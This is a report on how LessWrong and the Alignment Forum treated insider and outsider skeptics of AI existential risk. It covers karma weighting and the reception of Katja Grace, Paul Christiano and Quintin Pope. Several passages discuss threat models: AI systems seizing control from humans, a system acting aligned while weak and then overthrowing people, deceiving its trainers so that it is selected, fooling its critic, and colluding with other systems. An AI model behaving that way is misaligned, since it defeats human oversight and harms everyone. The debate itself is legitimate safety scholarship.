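# How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum Have Received Insider and Outsider Skeptics of AI Existential Risk

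## LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and how their votes work

LessWrong is a public discussion site about reasoning and decision-making, and one of the main places where people argue over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009 as a project of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. His essays attracted readers interested in both reasoning and AI. Ruby, the LessWrong team member who wrote the site's FAQ, gives this history as one reason the site has so many posts on AI.

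The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller, more technical site that the same team runs. It covers alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act in accordance with human values. The team announced a trial version on 10 July 2018 and officially launched the site on 29 October 2018, according to a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The Alignment Forum replaced the older Agent Foundations Forum.

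LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share their software and their database. LessWrong's programmers wrote the software in 2017 to replace a modified copy of Reddit's code, which had become difficult to maintain. The EA Forum ran on a copy of the new software for years. In a comment on *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*, a member of the LessWrong team recalled that the two teams agreed on a single codebase in 2021 and named it Forum Magnum. That arrangement is ending because the EA Forum is moving to new software, as Etherington (2026) announced in *EA Forum Update* in June 2026.

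Because the two sites share a database, every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, with an omega symbol and a second score beside it. When someone with Alignment Forum voting rights votes on the LessWrong copy, both scores change. The two scores can differ, so a quoted score is hard to interpret without knowing which one it is.

### Who may post

Anyone can open a LessWrong account, but a team member must approve a newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live. The team publishes the submissions it rejects, usually with a reason, and readers can look through them for good ones that the moderators misjudged, according to the team's announcement of the *Rejected Content Section*.

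One of those reasons, failure to acknowledge the standard responses and objections already well known on the site, bears directly on skeptics. The moderators included it among the common grounds for rejection in a draft list in *LW team is adjusting moderation policy*, and added that LessWrong's core readings run to over half a million words. They presumably want to avoid answering the same objections repeatedly, but the standard is likely to exclude critics who come from another field and have read little of the site. More recently, the team tightened its rules on text written by language models. It said in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that automatic rejection would now apply to approved users much as it does to new ones, and that the quality bar for newcomers had not changed.

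A text can bypass the newcomer's review if an approved user puts up a linkpost, a forum post that points to the text on another site. The author doesn't need to have an account or even know about the linkpost. The karma goes to the person who posted the link.

The Alignment Forum is much harder to enter than LessWrong. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a Q&A page its team revised in 2021, some 50 to 100 members could post and comment there without review and promote other people's writing from LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member; an offer usually comes only after several existing members are excited by a person's work. Everyone else can submit a post for review, or publish on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promotes it. The team said it built the forum because misaligned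 AI "may pose the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen". A critic who denies the risk there is therefore disputing the forum's reason for existing. That doesn't prove the critic will get a bad hearing, but a dissenter at a general machine learning conference is in a different position.

### The argument that skeptics doubt

The argument for existential risk from AI has many versions. This report uses a short one by Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts and set out the argument to look for holes in it. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) outlines the basic case in three steps.

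1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system will probably be goal-directed, meaning that it will act so as to bring particular outcomes about.
2. If so, the outcomes those systems aim at will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems would be able to take control of it from humans.

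Three arguments support the first step. Goal-directed systems are worth money because the owner can set an objective and leave the strategy to the machine. Training may also produce them even if nobody intends it. Finally, "coherence arguments" hold that a system with somewhat inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, and so may become more strongly goal-directed over time.

The second step depends on goals being hard to choose and hard to instil. Nobody has a usable way to specify what humans want. Most goals, pursued far enough, give a system a reason to control everything, because controlling resources helps with nearly any aim. Some people also argue that a future shaped by values only slightly different from ours would contain almost nothing of value. Bad goals can look fine for a while. Grace's example is a system told to maximise a company's revenue, which might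 earn its owners a profit until it had enough influence to do blatant harm. Even if someone found an acceptable goal, there is no known procedure for giving a powerful system any specific goal, and training may leave it with a different one.

The third step might happen quickly, with a superhuman system overwhelming humanity through better technology and strategy, perhaps after a cycle of self-improvement known as an intelligence explosion. Or AI systems might gradually accumulate power and resources simply by being much more intelligent than their human competitors.

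The argument needs every step, so a skeptic has to refute only one. The third step can happen by either of two routes, so a convincing argument against the intelligence explosion doesn't rule out the gradual route. Because every step says "probably", much of the disagreement is about how likely a step is, which is harder to settle in a comment thread than whether it holds at all.

### Four kinds of writer

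A *skeptic* thinks the basic case is weak or unproven, while an *optimist* thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, usually because controlling AI looks feasible. Many people are both, but someone can find an argument full of gaps and still fear its conclusion. Grace listed gaps in the basic case but wrote in the same text that a gap may be fillable, and that she might even expect a given one to have an answer. An optimist may accept that superhuman systems will have goals and would win a fight, and deny only that the goals will be bad.

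An *insider* is a critic who already had standing on the forums or in AI safety work when the criticism appeared. An *outsider* is a critic whose standing came from elsewhere, such as a university post, a company or an independent blog. Standing is a matter of degree, and a person's status on these sites roughly shows how much they have. Someone whose first comment is waiting for a moderator has the least. With 50 points of karma, the site's measure of approval, a LessWrong user can moderate comments on their own personal posts, including deleting them. With 2,000, they can also do this on their front-page posts. Writers whose work Alignment Forum members have promoted rank higher, and the members themselves rank highest. A professor with a public reputation in machine learning may have no standing on these sites, or may have an account and a few hundred points. Standing can also change over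 time, so a blogger who was an outsider when one essay appeared may be an insider by the next.

Critics' standing in the community is also correlated with their opinions, which makes it hard to compare how insiders and outsiders are received. Many insider critics still think the risk is serious. If their posts do well and an outsider's dismissal of the whole subject does badly, readers may be favouring insiders, the milder claim, or the better-informed one.

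### From votes to a score

Every post and comment has an upvote and a downvote button. LessWrong asks users to treat an upvote as "I want to see more of this" and a downvote as the opposite, and to vote on the item rather than its author. Users can cast an ordinary vote (one click) or a strong vote (on a computer, click and hold).

How much the vote counts depends on the voter's own karma. These are some of the weights that LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last edited in April 2024, gives:

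| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The score of an item, its karma, is then

score = (total weight of upvotes) − (total weight of downvotes)

and a user's karma is the sum of the scores on everything they have written. This makes the system circular by design. People whose writing the community liked get heavier votes, and use them on the next person's writing. Ruby's FAQ defends it as a way to give more influence to users who have earned the community's respect and trust than to new sign-ups. A commenter on a later copy of LessWrong's *Vote Strength* recalled another part of the motive, which was to stop waves of new users from swamping the site and its culture. For a spammer or a passing mob this is clearly the right design.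 For a dispute in which long-standing users mostly hold one view and recent arrivals another, the same weights push the score toward the long-standing view, whoever is right.

Strong votes cause most of the difference between a score and a head count. One strong downvote from a user with 10,000 karma cancels nine ordinary upvotes from new accounts. Another commenter on the weights page went through six weeks of their own voting and found that they gave strong votes to at most 1 or 2 percent of comments, but said that they often used them during community controversies. If this one person's habit is common, scores differ most from a head count on posts about those controversies, where people most want to know how many voters are on each side.

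The same commenter mentioned that the software gives every new post a strong upvote from its author, so a post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9 points and a newcomer's starts at 1. That 8-point difference is negligible in a final score of 200 but significant in a final score of 12.

The vote weights have also changed. A LessWrong user pointed out that ordinary votes were once worth up to 3 points, and that the site capped them at 2 in February 2020. Scores from 2018 and 2023 are therefore not quite comparable.

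### Two posts at 40

Suppose two posts, both with a score of 40, both by authors with 2,500 karma, whose automatic strong upvote is worth 7.

Six other people vote on the first post, and none of them downvote it. Three have over 10,000 karma and give it strong upvotes, which add 27 points in total. The other three have a little over 1,000 karma and give it ordinary upvotes, which add 6. With the 7 points from the author's own vote, the post's score is 40.

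The second post divides readers. Besides the author, 59 people upvote it, casting 30 ordinary votes of weight 2, 25 ordinary votes of weight 1, and 4 strong votes of weight 9. Another 40 downvote it, casting 24 ordinary votes of weight 2, 13 of weight 1, and 3 strong votes of weight 9.

| | First post | Second post |
|---|---|---|
| People voting up | 7 | 60 |
| People voting down | 0 | 40 |
| Weight of upvotes | 40 | 128 |
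| Weight of downvotes | 0 | 88 |
| Score | 40 | 40 |
| Vote count | 7 | 100 |

The second post had a far larger audience, and two-fifths of those who voted on it downvoted it. Anyone who saw only the two scores would think the posts were equally well received, because a score without a vote count doesn't show how divided the readers were.

LessWrong shows the vote count, meaning the number of people who voted up or down, when a reader hovers over the score. Every vote weighs at least 1, so a hundred upvotes would produce a score of at least 100. A score of 40 on a hundred votes therefore means that some people voted against, but not how many. With weights running from 1 to 16, there could be anywhere from 4 downvotes (all very heavy) to 91 (all light, against nine very heavy upvotes). Real votes fall well inside those limits; if all hundred had weight 2, for instance, the split would be 60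 to 40. A low score on a high count shows that voters were divided, but not in what proportion. A high score on a low count doesn't prove unanimity either, because half a dozen strong upvotes easily outweigh one strong downvote.

In *Meta*, an old LessWrong thread about karma and unpopular positions, one participant thought the system worked about as well as anyone could expect and asked for only one change, separate tallies of upvotes and downvotes, so that a controversial comment would look different from a dull one. Participants also recalled that scores moved a lot in the first days. One had seen contrarian posts drop within minutes and climb back later, and another said that some of their best-scoring comments had begun below −2. These are only recollections, but they are enough reason to give a date with any score. Stored copies of forum pages often omit the vote count and sometimes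 the score as well.

### The agreement vote

For most of LessWrong's history, comments had a single vote. A downvote could mean that a comment was badly argued or merely that the voter thought it false, and during this period a participant in the *Meta* thread asked for the site to state which. In January 2022 the team tested extra votes on an *Open Thread* (2022), where users argued over whether commenters should have to opt in to them. By 25 June 2022 LessWrong had a second vote on all new comments. That day, david_reinstein (2022) proposed in *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?* that the EA Forum copy the system. He quoted a description of it, with the usual karma vote on the left of a comment and a vote on agreement with its content on the right, and passed on complaints, including that it was visually confusing. The EA Forum adopted the system within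 a few months.

Agreement votes don't affect the author's karma. In principle, the two scores together can show whether a skeptic got a fair hearing. A skeptic's comment with +30 karma and −20 agreement is one that readers think is wrong but are glad to have, whereas one with −10 karma and −20 agreement is one they would rather not have seen. It is less certain that voters separate the two questions cleanly. Some users said from the start that they had trouble telling "I want more of this" from "I agree", and some expected the two scores to usually move together.

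The agreement vote was introduced in mid-2022 and applies only to comments. Earlier comments have only a karma score, which is ambiguous, and posts of any date still have only karma. So there is no direct record of how many readers agreed with a critic's essay, and the evidence on agreement comes from the replies to it.

### What a score does to a post

Votes also affect how many people see a post or comment. LessWrong orders the recent posts on its home page with the same formula as Hacker News, a technology news site, which weighs score against age, so posts with more karma stay near the top for longer. A few early downvotes can therefore keep a post from later readers who might have voted it back up. One user complained beneath the FAQ that most people look only at the top-scoring comments, so that good early comments keep gaining karma while good late ones go unread. At the time of the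 *Meta* thread, the software hid any comment that scored below −2. The site now also automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can post, so an unpopular critic who has an answer to the replies may still be slow to post it.

Moderators also sort new posts into "Frontpage" posts, which everyone sees by default, and "Personal blogposts", which readers have to look for. A frontpage post should be of lasting interest and should try to explain rather than persuade. A polemic on either side of the AI risk debate could easily miss that standard. The team curates about three posts a week, which go out to a mailing list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Two essays of equal merit can have very different vote counts because only one went out in that email.

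### The annual review

Once a year, LessWrong users review posts from an earlier year. They nominate the posts they think have lasted, write reviews of them, and vote again. This second vote comes at least a year after publication, when the argument in the comments is over and some of a post's predictions may have come true or failed. If a critical post got a middling score in its first week but did well in the review, it has persuaded somebody of something, or at least has proved useful to argue with.

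The review is also limited as evidence. If nobody nominates a post, users don't reassess it, and one can't tell whether they rejected it or forgot it. The reviewers come from the same community as the first voters, so a bias that most of them share would still affect the results a year later. The review also covers only posts on the site, so a criticism that an outsider published elsewhere and nobody posted to LessWrong isn't eligible, however much the forum's users argued about it.

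## Members who questioned the case for AI risk

Katja Grace began one piece with an outline of the basic case for AI risk and spent most of the rest listing the holes she saw in it. She published the list on the AI Impacts website on 31 August 2022 and on LessWrong on 14 October, and it also appeared on the Alignment Forum. It is a good test of how the forums treat skeptical members, because she questioned all three steps of the argument.

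Grace also admitted that she was presenting arguments that had occurred to her and had not done a literature review. She hoped to read other people's arguments at some point, "but this is not that day". Moderators can reject a newcomer's post for ignoring the well-known responses, but Grace was an established writer and didn't have to pass that check.

### Grace's objections

Her first group of objections concerned goals. Grace thought that "goal-directed" was a vague term and that the basic case used it in more than one sense. The dangerous kind is utility maximisation, which means always taking the action that scores best on one fixed measure of how the world should be. A utility maximiser has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, which brings it into conflict with almost everybody. Her example was one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things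 to be cubes. They could agree on red cubes, but they are probably still in conflict if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

Economic pressure and training might produce something much weaker than a utility maximiser. Grace called machines that push toward particular goals without being utility maximisers "pseudo-agents". She argued that they can certainly exist, because exact utility maximisation takes more computation than any physical system could perform. A pseudo-agent might reliably tidy a house or run someone's social media accounts without any internal pressure to become more consistent. She added that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

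She then questioned whether the goals would be bad. She suggested that small differences between an AI system's values and human values might not be catastrophic, that AI systems might learn human values well enough through machine learning, and that many goals might give a system no realistic incentive to take over the universe.

She challenged the third step by arguing that being cleverer may not be enough to win. Among humans, competence doesn't seem to outweigh every other advantage. People who work together and use good tools that have no goals of their own might keep up with AI agents. AI systems would also need humans to trust them, and some tasks may leave little room to improve on human performance. If AI took over the world's mental work slowly, people would have more time to learn how to control it.

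Finally, she thought the basic case proved too much. Corporations also pursue goals, can do things no individual can, and don't want exactly what humanity wants, so if the case were sound as stated, they would seem to pose an existential risk too.

For each gap, she described what the world might look like if the gap mattered, which gave readers something concrete to dispute. She guessed that enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly to make existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could conclude from this that it was overwhelmingly likely.

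### The argument about faces

The longest argument in the comments was about Grace's analogy between human values and human faces. Yudkowsky had long maintained that human value is fragile, meaning that if a machine's goals left out a single component, such as the human dislike of boredom, an otherwise good future could lose nearly all its worth. Grace answered that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet machine learning systems that produce faces don't make that kind of mistake, because they learn the whole pattern from examples and nobody has to list every feature. Grace suggested that such systems might learn human values the same way.

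Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied on Twitter after Ronny Fernandez asked him, Yudkowsky and a third person for their opinions. The third person copied Soares's answer into the LessWrong comments. His only line about faces was, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". When pressed to explain, Soares agreed that AI systems can figure out what a face is, but said that asking one for the most facelike thing possible produces something that doesn't look much like a human face. He said he had many other objections, including doubt about whether anyone could aim a system at a human concept even if the system had learned it.

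A commenter thought the request itself was confused. The face generators people were discussing were mostly generative adversarial networks, which have two parts. A generator turns a list of random numbers, called latents, into an image. A discriminator tries to tell the generator's images from real photographs, and each part improves by competing with the other. "The most facelike image" could then mean two things:

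- It could be the image the generator produces from its most probable latents. The latents follow a bell curve centred on zero, so one simply sets them all to zero. The commenter did this with a well-known generator, StyleGAN2-ADA, and posted the result, an ordinary human face.
- It could be the image to which the discriminator, or some other face detector, gives its highest score. The commenter guessed that Soares meant this, but asked why it mattered, since nobody uses a face generator that way.

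Another participant had a technical quibble about the zero-latent test. The most probable latents don't necessarily give the most probable image, because the generator stretches some regions of latent space and squeezes others. If the generator g is invertible, the density of an image x is

p(x) = p(z) · |det ∂z/∂x|, where z = g⁻¹(x)

and the second factor can move the peak. The participant still expected the test to come out the same way, and suggested repeating it with an invertible generator.

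The main defence of Soares was that the image the discriminator scores highest is the right comparison, because an AI system with goals would use its concepts to search for whatever scores highest. The defender gave the example of someone trying to write a really good essay, who wants the one that scores highest on their own sense of what makes an essay good, not the most typical one. The defender added that the most probable text under a language model is one word, or the same word over and over if one corrects for length. In symbols, a face generator draws a sample s from a distribution p(s), whereas a planner looks for the s that maximises a score U(s).

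The difference matters because a search for the highest-scoring plan also finds the scorer's mistakes. Suppose a learned scorer misjudges one plan in 10,000, and its mistakes include giving top scores to some terrible plans. A system that picks a plan at random will almost never pick one of those. A system that scores ten million plans and picks the one with the highest score will have about a thousand misjudged plans in its pool, and could easily pick a terrible one. So a scorer can be very accurate on ordinary cases and still be unsafe to maximise.

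Two commenters argued about this at length, mostly without addressing each other's points. One insisted that modern image generators, unlike older methods such as DeepDream, don't maximise facelikeness, so Soares had misunderstood why they work. The other replied that this was the point, because the success of generators that don't maximise anything is poor evidence about a system that does. A third participant brought in reinforcement learning, where one common design trains an "actor" to choose actions and a "critic" to grade them. If the critic stops learning while the actor continues, the actor can find behaviour that fools the critic. The same participant predicted that the face the discriminator scored highest would look at least as weird as DeepDream's pictures, but hadn't tested this.

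Some participants doubted that an AI system would search for whatever most strongly activates its own concepts. One pointed out that people don't do this. Someone might well be drawn to a person who triggered their idea of an awesome relationship as strongly as possible, but they don't go looking for that person and wouldn't want to. Another commenter observed that an image that maximally activated a human's face-detecting circuitry would probably look grotesque too, and humans function despite this. If AI systems choose actions as people do, their concepts may not have to work in such extreme cases.

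Fernandez added a weakness in the analogy unrelated to maximisation. People are perfect judges of whether something is a human face, but not of whether a possible future is good. Training data might therefore include plans that look wonderful to human graders but are awful, and a system that learned the human judgements perfectly would learn those errors too.

Grace's side had the stronger argument about image generators, which learn a complicated concept without leaving out anything important. Soares's picture of a maximally facelike image doesn't describe how they work. But his defenders were right that safety might require much more, namely a score that stays accurate when a capable system searches for whatever scores highest. Whether safety does require such a score depends on how future AI systems make decisions, and nobody in the thread could settle the question.

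The thread then turned into an argument about what Yudkowsky had originally claimed. One long-standing participant wrote in exasperation that they had spent a decade explaining that an AI system would of course know what humans care about but wouldn't care itself, so learning human values had never been the problem. Others thought the record was less clear. One quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Magical Categories", which mocked the idea of getting a chess player by running a neural network over winning and losing sequences of moves, and noted that the chess program AlphaZero learns from playing itself in more or less this way. Another thought the timing was crucial. They argued that a superhuman system will eventually learn what humans value, but its makers need a good model of those values earlier, while they can still build it into the system's goals, and that the success of deep learning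 makes it more likely they will have one in time. Someone who agreed that Yudkowsky had been wrong on this still worried that a system might learn human values very well, act on them only while it was weak, and overthrow humans once it was strong.

This was the most heated part of the discussion, and the heat was between commenters. Nobody in it directed the same irritation at Grace.

### The other replies

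Soares answered the rest of the post just as briefly. He wrote that narrow systems that don't optimise for anything can exist but won't matter. He argued that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells, show that some enormous powers are out of reach only because we don't understand enough. He said humans can't combine into a superintelligent corporation, but if they could, it would be important to give it the right values first. He also praised Grace for saying what she thought, and again for doing so when it was "potentially locally unpopular". He apologised that he was probably too busy to give more than a tweet.

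It was generous, but when a busy expert writes one-liners, other people have to do most of the work. The argument about faces began with readers trying to work out what he had meant.

Wei Dai, a longtime member, objected to the structure of Grace's argument. He suggested taking each scenario in which one of her gaps turned out to matter and asking what obstacles to lasting safety would remain. He thought that anyone who listed these obstacles might come to see catastrophe as overwhelmingly likely after all, and his own estimate was 80 percent. Another commenter broadly agreed, having made a similar complaint about an earlier report on AI risk. The complaint was that people tend to reach a low estimate if they ask only how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, and not how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This objection is serious, but it sets a higher standard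 than Grace did. She was asking whether the basic case shows that AI will probably take control from humans, and a world can fall short of lasting safety for reasons the basic case doesn't mention.

One reader answered the post section by section. They partly accepted its point about goals, if it meant that AI systems won't necessarily have a zealous drive to control everything. But they argued that the more groups build such systems, the likelier it is that one of them builds a zealous one, and that it isn't obvious the docile systems would do what was needed to stop it. The reader thought the post's points about power suggested that trouble would come later, rather than not at all. Groups of humans may outperform individuals, and humans may gain from tools, but the reader expected AI systems to eventually form groups too, and to use tools and invent new ones. They also argued that trust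 stops being a barrier once AI systems can start companies and need only trust each other, possibly copies of themselves.

Grace also argued that a superhuman AI system rapidly destroying the world seems unlikely on its face, since nothing has ever done it. The same reader replied that a small team, or even one person, could probably already start several deadly pandemics at once. In the reader's view, the fact that nobody has done so suggests that no one of even moderate competence is trying, so the lack of past successes is little evidence of how hard it would be.

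Someone used her example of corporations to argue the opposite. Corporations are building AI the fastest, they said, and their interests don't match humanity's long-term future, so a person who had warned 500 years ago that corporations would lead to the destruction of life on Earth might look correct today.

A smaller dispute was about chess ratings, which Grace had used to argue that humans differ widely in ability. She put the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 points, compared with perhaps 400 to 2,800 between amateur play and random moves. This variation matters to her argument because if humans were all nearly alike, their history would be weak evidence of how much intelligence matters. A commenter objected that she had switched from general intelligence to skill at a particular task. Ratings depend heavily on practice, and one paper had found a correlation of only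 about 0.24 between most measures of cognitive ability and chess performance. Testing her claim would require comparing people of very different intelligence who had practised about the same amount.

Many readers welcomed Grace's post. One said it captured much of why they put the chance of doom at only about 45 percent. Another agreed that many arguments about AI risk prove too much, and found it refreshing to imagine so many unorthodox futures. This member had left a draft unpublished for three months, asking why humans with different values mostly don't want to kill each other if slightly wrong values are supposed to be so disastrous. They had stopped pressing the point because they couldn't get others to see it. In their comment on Grace's post they said they might publish the draft, and they later edited the comment to say that they had. A well-received critical post had made it easier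 for this member to raise a doubt about the standard view again, though one case doesn't show that skeptics on LessWrong generally keep quiet.

A moderator then curated the post, which sent it to LessWrong's mailing list. The moderator disagreed with most of the arguments, or at least thought they omitted major considerations already discussed on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, but still found it valuable to work through them. The rejection guidelines warn newcomers about this kind of omission. Curating the post was probably the right decision anyway, since the post had set off a good discussion. A newcomer whose post had the same fault would have needed a moderator to be as forgiving before anyone had read it.

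Members also replied at greater length. Fernandez and Ege Erdil published a conversation about the post. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein wrote *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022), which appeared on 19 October, only five days after Grace's post reached LessWrong, and which began by referring to its reception. Under their response, a reader raised the question of cooperation between AI systems, and one of the two conceded that they had not dealt with it well in their reply to her third group of objections. Collusion between AI systems was one way for things to go badly, this author wrote, but not the only one. If AI capabilities rose very fast, AI systems would be unlikely to go on taking part in human institutions indefinitely. The hope that they will do so can therefore contribute at most

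1 − p(fast takeoff)

to anyone's optimism. A person who thinks a fast takeoff 30 percent likely can get no more than 70 percent from it. The author admitted that it was harder to make an airtight case for existential risk this way.

### How the post scored

In a 6 April 2025 copy of LessWrong's list of 2022 posts, Grace's post had 371 points and 124 comments. Its score was the 20th highest of the year's 5,330 posts. By 13 December 2025 its score was 369, still the highest on *Object-Level AI Risk Skepticism*, a LessWrong page that collects posts critical of the main arguments for AI risk. Quintin Pope's objections to Yudkowsky had 357. No vote count is available, so the number of people who voted against Grace's post is unknown. Its place on the mailing list must also have brought in voters.

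Grace's post ranked 18th of the 168 posts in the final vote of LessWrong's annual review, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* explains that a post needed at least one review to reach that vote, and that voters had to at least skim the reviews first. Grace's post had one reviewer, who called it still one of the clearest and most comprehensive resources on the case against existential risk and had pointed people to it several times. The reviewer found her outline of the basic case and her section on goals the most useful parts.

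Established users, the 121 of 333 voters with at least 1,000 karma, cast 56 percent of the votes in the review (2,801 of 5,007). One would expect these users to be the most invested in the forum's usual view of AI, yet the vote still ranked a broad attack on that view above nearly everything else from that year. But the scale ran from "good" (1 point) through "important" (4) to "extremely important" (9), and a voter can think a post is important without believing it. The negative votes are also hard to interpret. One commenter on *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* pointed out that the technically optimal strategy includes giving −1 to lots of posts, and vaguely recalled some people saying they had done so.

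Grace had another post on the 2022 list, "Let's think about slowing down AI", which treats the danger as a reason to consider delay. It had 551 points in the April 2025 copy and came fourth in the review. The skeptical post did less well, though not badly, and Grace's reputation presumably helped both about equally. The posts also differ in subject and timing, so the whole gap shouldn't be attributed to opinion.

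### Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" scored much higher. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, so few people had more standing on the subject. He published the post on 19 June 2022, two weeks after Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. On 6 April 2025, Christiano's post had 898 points and 223 comments on LessWrong. Among posts from 2022, only "AGI Ruin" scored higher, with 929. In the review, "AGI Ruin" came first and Christiano's post third. There is no vote count for his post either.

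This doesn't prove that LessWrong rewards dissent, although Christiano did dispute a good deal. He thought Yudkowsky was far too confident and that much of the reasoning didn't support the conclusions. For instance, he accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that humanity must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that it can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before then, which doesn't follow from the first.

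But he also agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity. He accepted that the danger was real at every step of the basic case, and argued about how likely it was and what could be done. Someone who thinks AI risk is the most important problem in the world could comfortably upvote his post, and might even prefer it to Yudkowsky's because it left more hope that their work could help. The post's success shows that members could contradict the site's founder in public and be rewarded for it, but it is weak evidence about how members would treat someone who denied that there was much of a problem.

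Grace is the better test, though not a perfect one, since she also called the risk a reasonable concern.

Christiano's arguments drew criticism. A later LessWrong post, "Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky", linked to the page for the 2022 review, so members were still debating the dispute well after the first round of comments.

### Members' criticisms of the 2025 book

Christiano's objection about selective breeding came up again three years later, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. Some members complained that the two had still not answered it.

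Christiano objected to an analogy that Yudkowsky often uses. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, yet humans ended up wanting other things and now use contraception. Similarly, a company might train an AI system toward one aim and end up with one that pursues another. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because breeders, like AI developers, can look at their results and change course. He argued that if someone had deliberately bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, they would quite likely have turned out that way, at least within the present range of human abilities. The method might eventually fail, but perhaps only far beyond that range.

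A member had made a related point under Grace's post in 2022, arguing that evolution favoured anything that would help wolves survive but did not produce wolves with biological sniper rifles. On this view, knowing what a process selects for isn't enough to predict what it will produce, and one has to look at how the training works.

One reply to Christiano is that breeders choose animals by how they behave, and a sufficiently clever animal could behave well in order to be chosen, just as an AI system might act on human values only while it is weak. This may be a good answer, but it needs an argument that AI systems will become capable of such deception before their developers can detect it. The complaint was that the book didn't give readers such an argument that engaged with the breeding comparison.

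No dated scores or vote counts are available for members' 2025 and 2026 criticisms of the book, so it is unclear whether voters received them better or worse than Grace's post.

Other critics thought the book overconfident, as Christiano had thought Yudkowsky in 2022. A defender replied to one of them, a blogger, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. The defender wrote that the charge rested on a basic misunderstanding, because Yudkowsky and Soares were not arguing that readers should give their thesis a probability above 90 percent. If that is right, it answers some of the complaints about confidence, but it doesn't answer the objection about breeding, which is about whether the analogy with evolution supports the thesis in the first place.

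## Optimists from machine learning on the forums

Grace and Christiano doubted parts of the case for AI risk but still took the danger seriously. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, both machine learning researchers, were far more optimistic. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5 percent in 2023. The next year he and Belrose put the chance of AI systems spontaneously plotting against humans at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Both knew the pessimists' arguments well and answered them in detail. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who read their drafts, attacked some of the same arguments, though mainly because he thought they were badly reasoned.

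### Pope's objections to Yudkowsky

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued on the podcast *Bankless* that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope answered the interview claim by claim in "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'". He called himself an "alignment insider" and had been posting on LessWrong for over two years. He wrote the post partly because he had seen complaints that optimists never engaged with the pessimists' specific arguments. The economist Robin Hanson links this lack of engagement to insiders' private vocabulary.

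His central argument was against Yudkowsky's analogy between natural selection and AI training, to which Christiano also objected. He thought we could learn "roughly nothing" from it about how hard alignment is in machine learning. He argued that evolution could shape only the brain's learning process and reward circuits, not the values a person later learns. It also could not have attached rewards to the idea of genetic fitness, because ancestral humans had no such idea. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, acts directly on whatever the network has learned. A modern system will also have a concept of human values while its developers are still training it.

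Yudkowsky's example was ice cream, which humans love even though it didn't exist when they evolved. Pope explained this as ordinary reinforcement learning. Ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt had more children, so humans inherited circuits that reward eating them. When a modern person eats ice cream, those circuits fire and make the person more likely to eat it again. Pope's lesson for AI was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admitted that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact form they don't know, but he didn't think it required a new kind of AI.

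Pope also objected to Yudkowsky's picture of a vast space of possible minds with all of humanity in one tiny corner. He argued that real data in many dimensions usually lie on low-dimensional surfaces, and that the minds people could build soon probably do too. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by varying only 40 numbers.

On 13 December 2025 the post had 357 points on LessWrong, slightly fewer than Grace's. No vote count is available, nor is a score for the copy Pope posted on the EA Forum. The comments there were warm. One reader called the post one of the best things they had read in recent years on the big picture of alignment, and another wrote a long summary for people outside machine learning.

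The most substantial criticism came from a LessWrong commenter who answered many of the post's points individually. On ice cream, the commenter asked whether Pope was proposing to "use the true reward function", which would assume the problem away. Evolution's training examples couldn't distinguish the good foods of the ancestral environment from anything sweet and fatty. A developer who knows exactly what they want may have the same trouble, because they can convey it only through examples. Those examples may fit several rules that later give different results.

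Pope answered that he was denying that ice cream illustrates a failure of reinforcement learning, not proposing anything. He counted the experiences of one lifetime as the training data, so in his view a person who gets rewarded for eating ice cream and then eats more of it has learned just what the rewards taught. The commenter counted evolutionary history as training too, and compared it to the long initial training of a language model and the lifetime to the model's later use.

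I think Pope was right that the learner did what its rewards encouraged. But AI developers still have to supply the rewards, and they share some of evolution's difficulty in doing so. Unlike evolution, they can look at the results and change course, an advantage Christiano claimed for animal breeders.

The two also argued about "security mindset", the habit in computer security of assuming that an adversary will find every flaw. Pope thought it a poor guide to both training AI and raising children. The commenter, who lived with three small children, offered childproofing as a counterexample. By the end, both agreed that a training process isn't an adversary but that a misaligned AI system would be. They still disagreed about how many combinations of training data and scoring rule would produce such a system.

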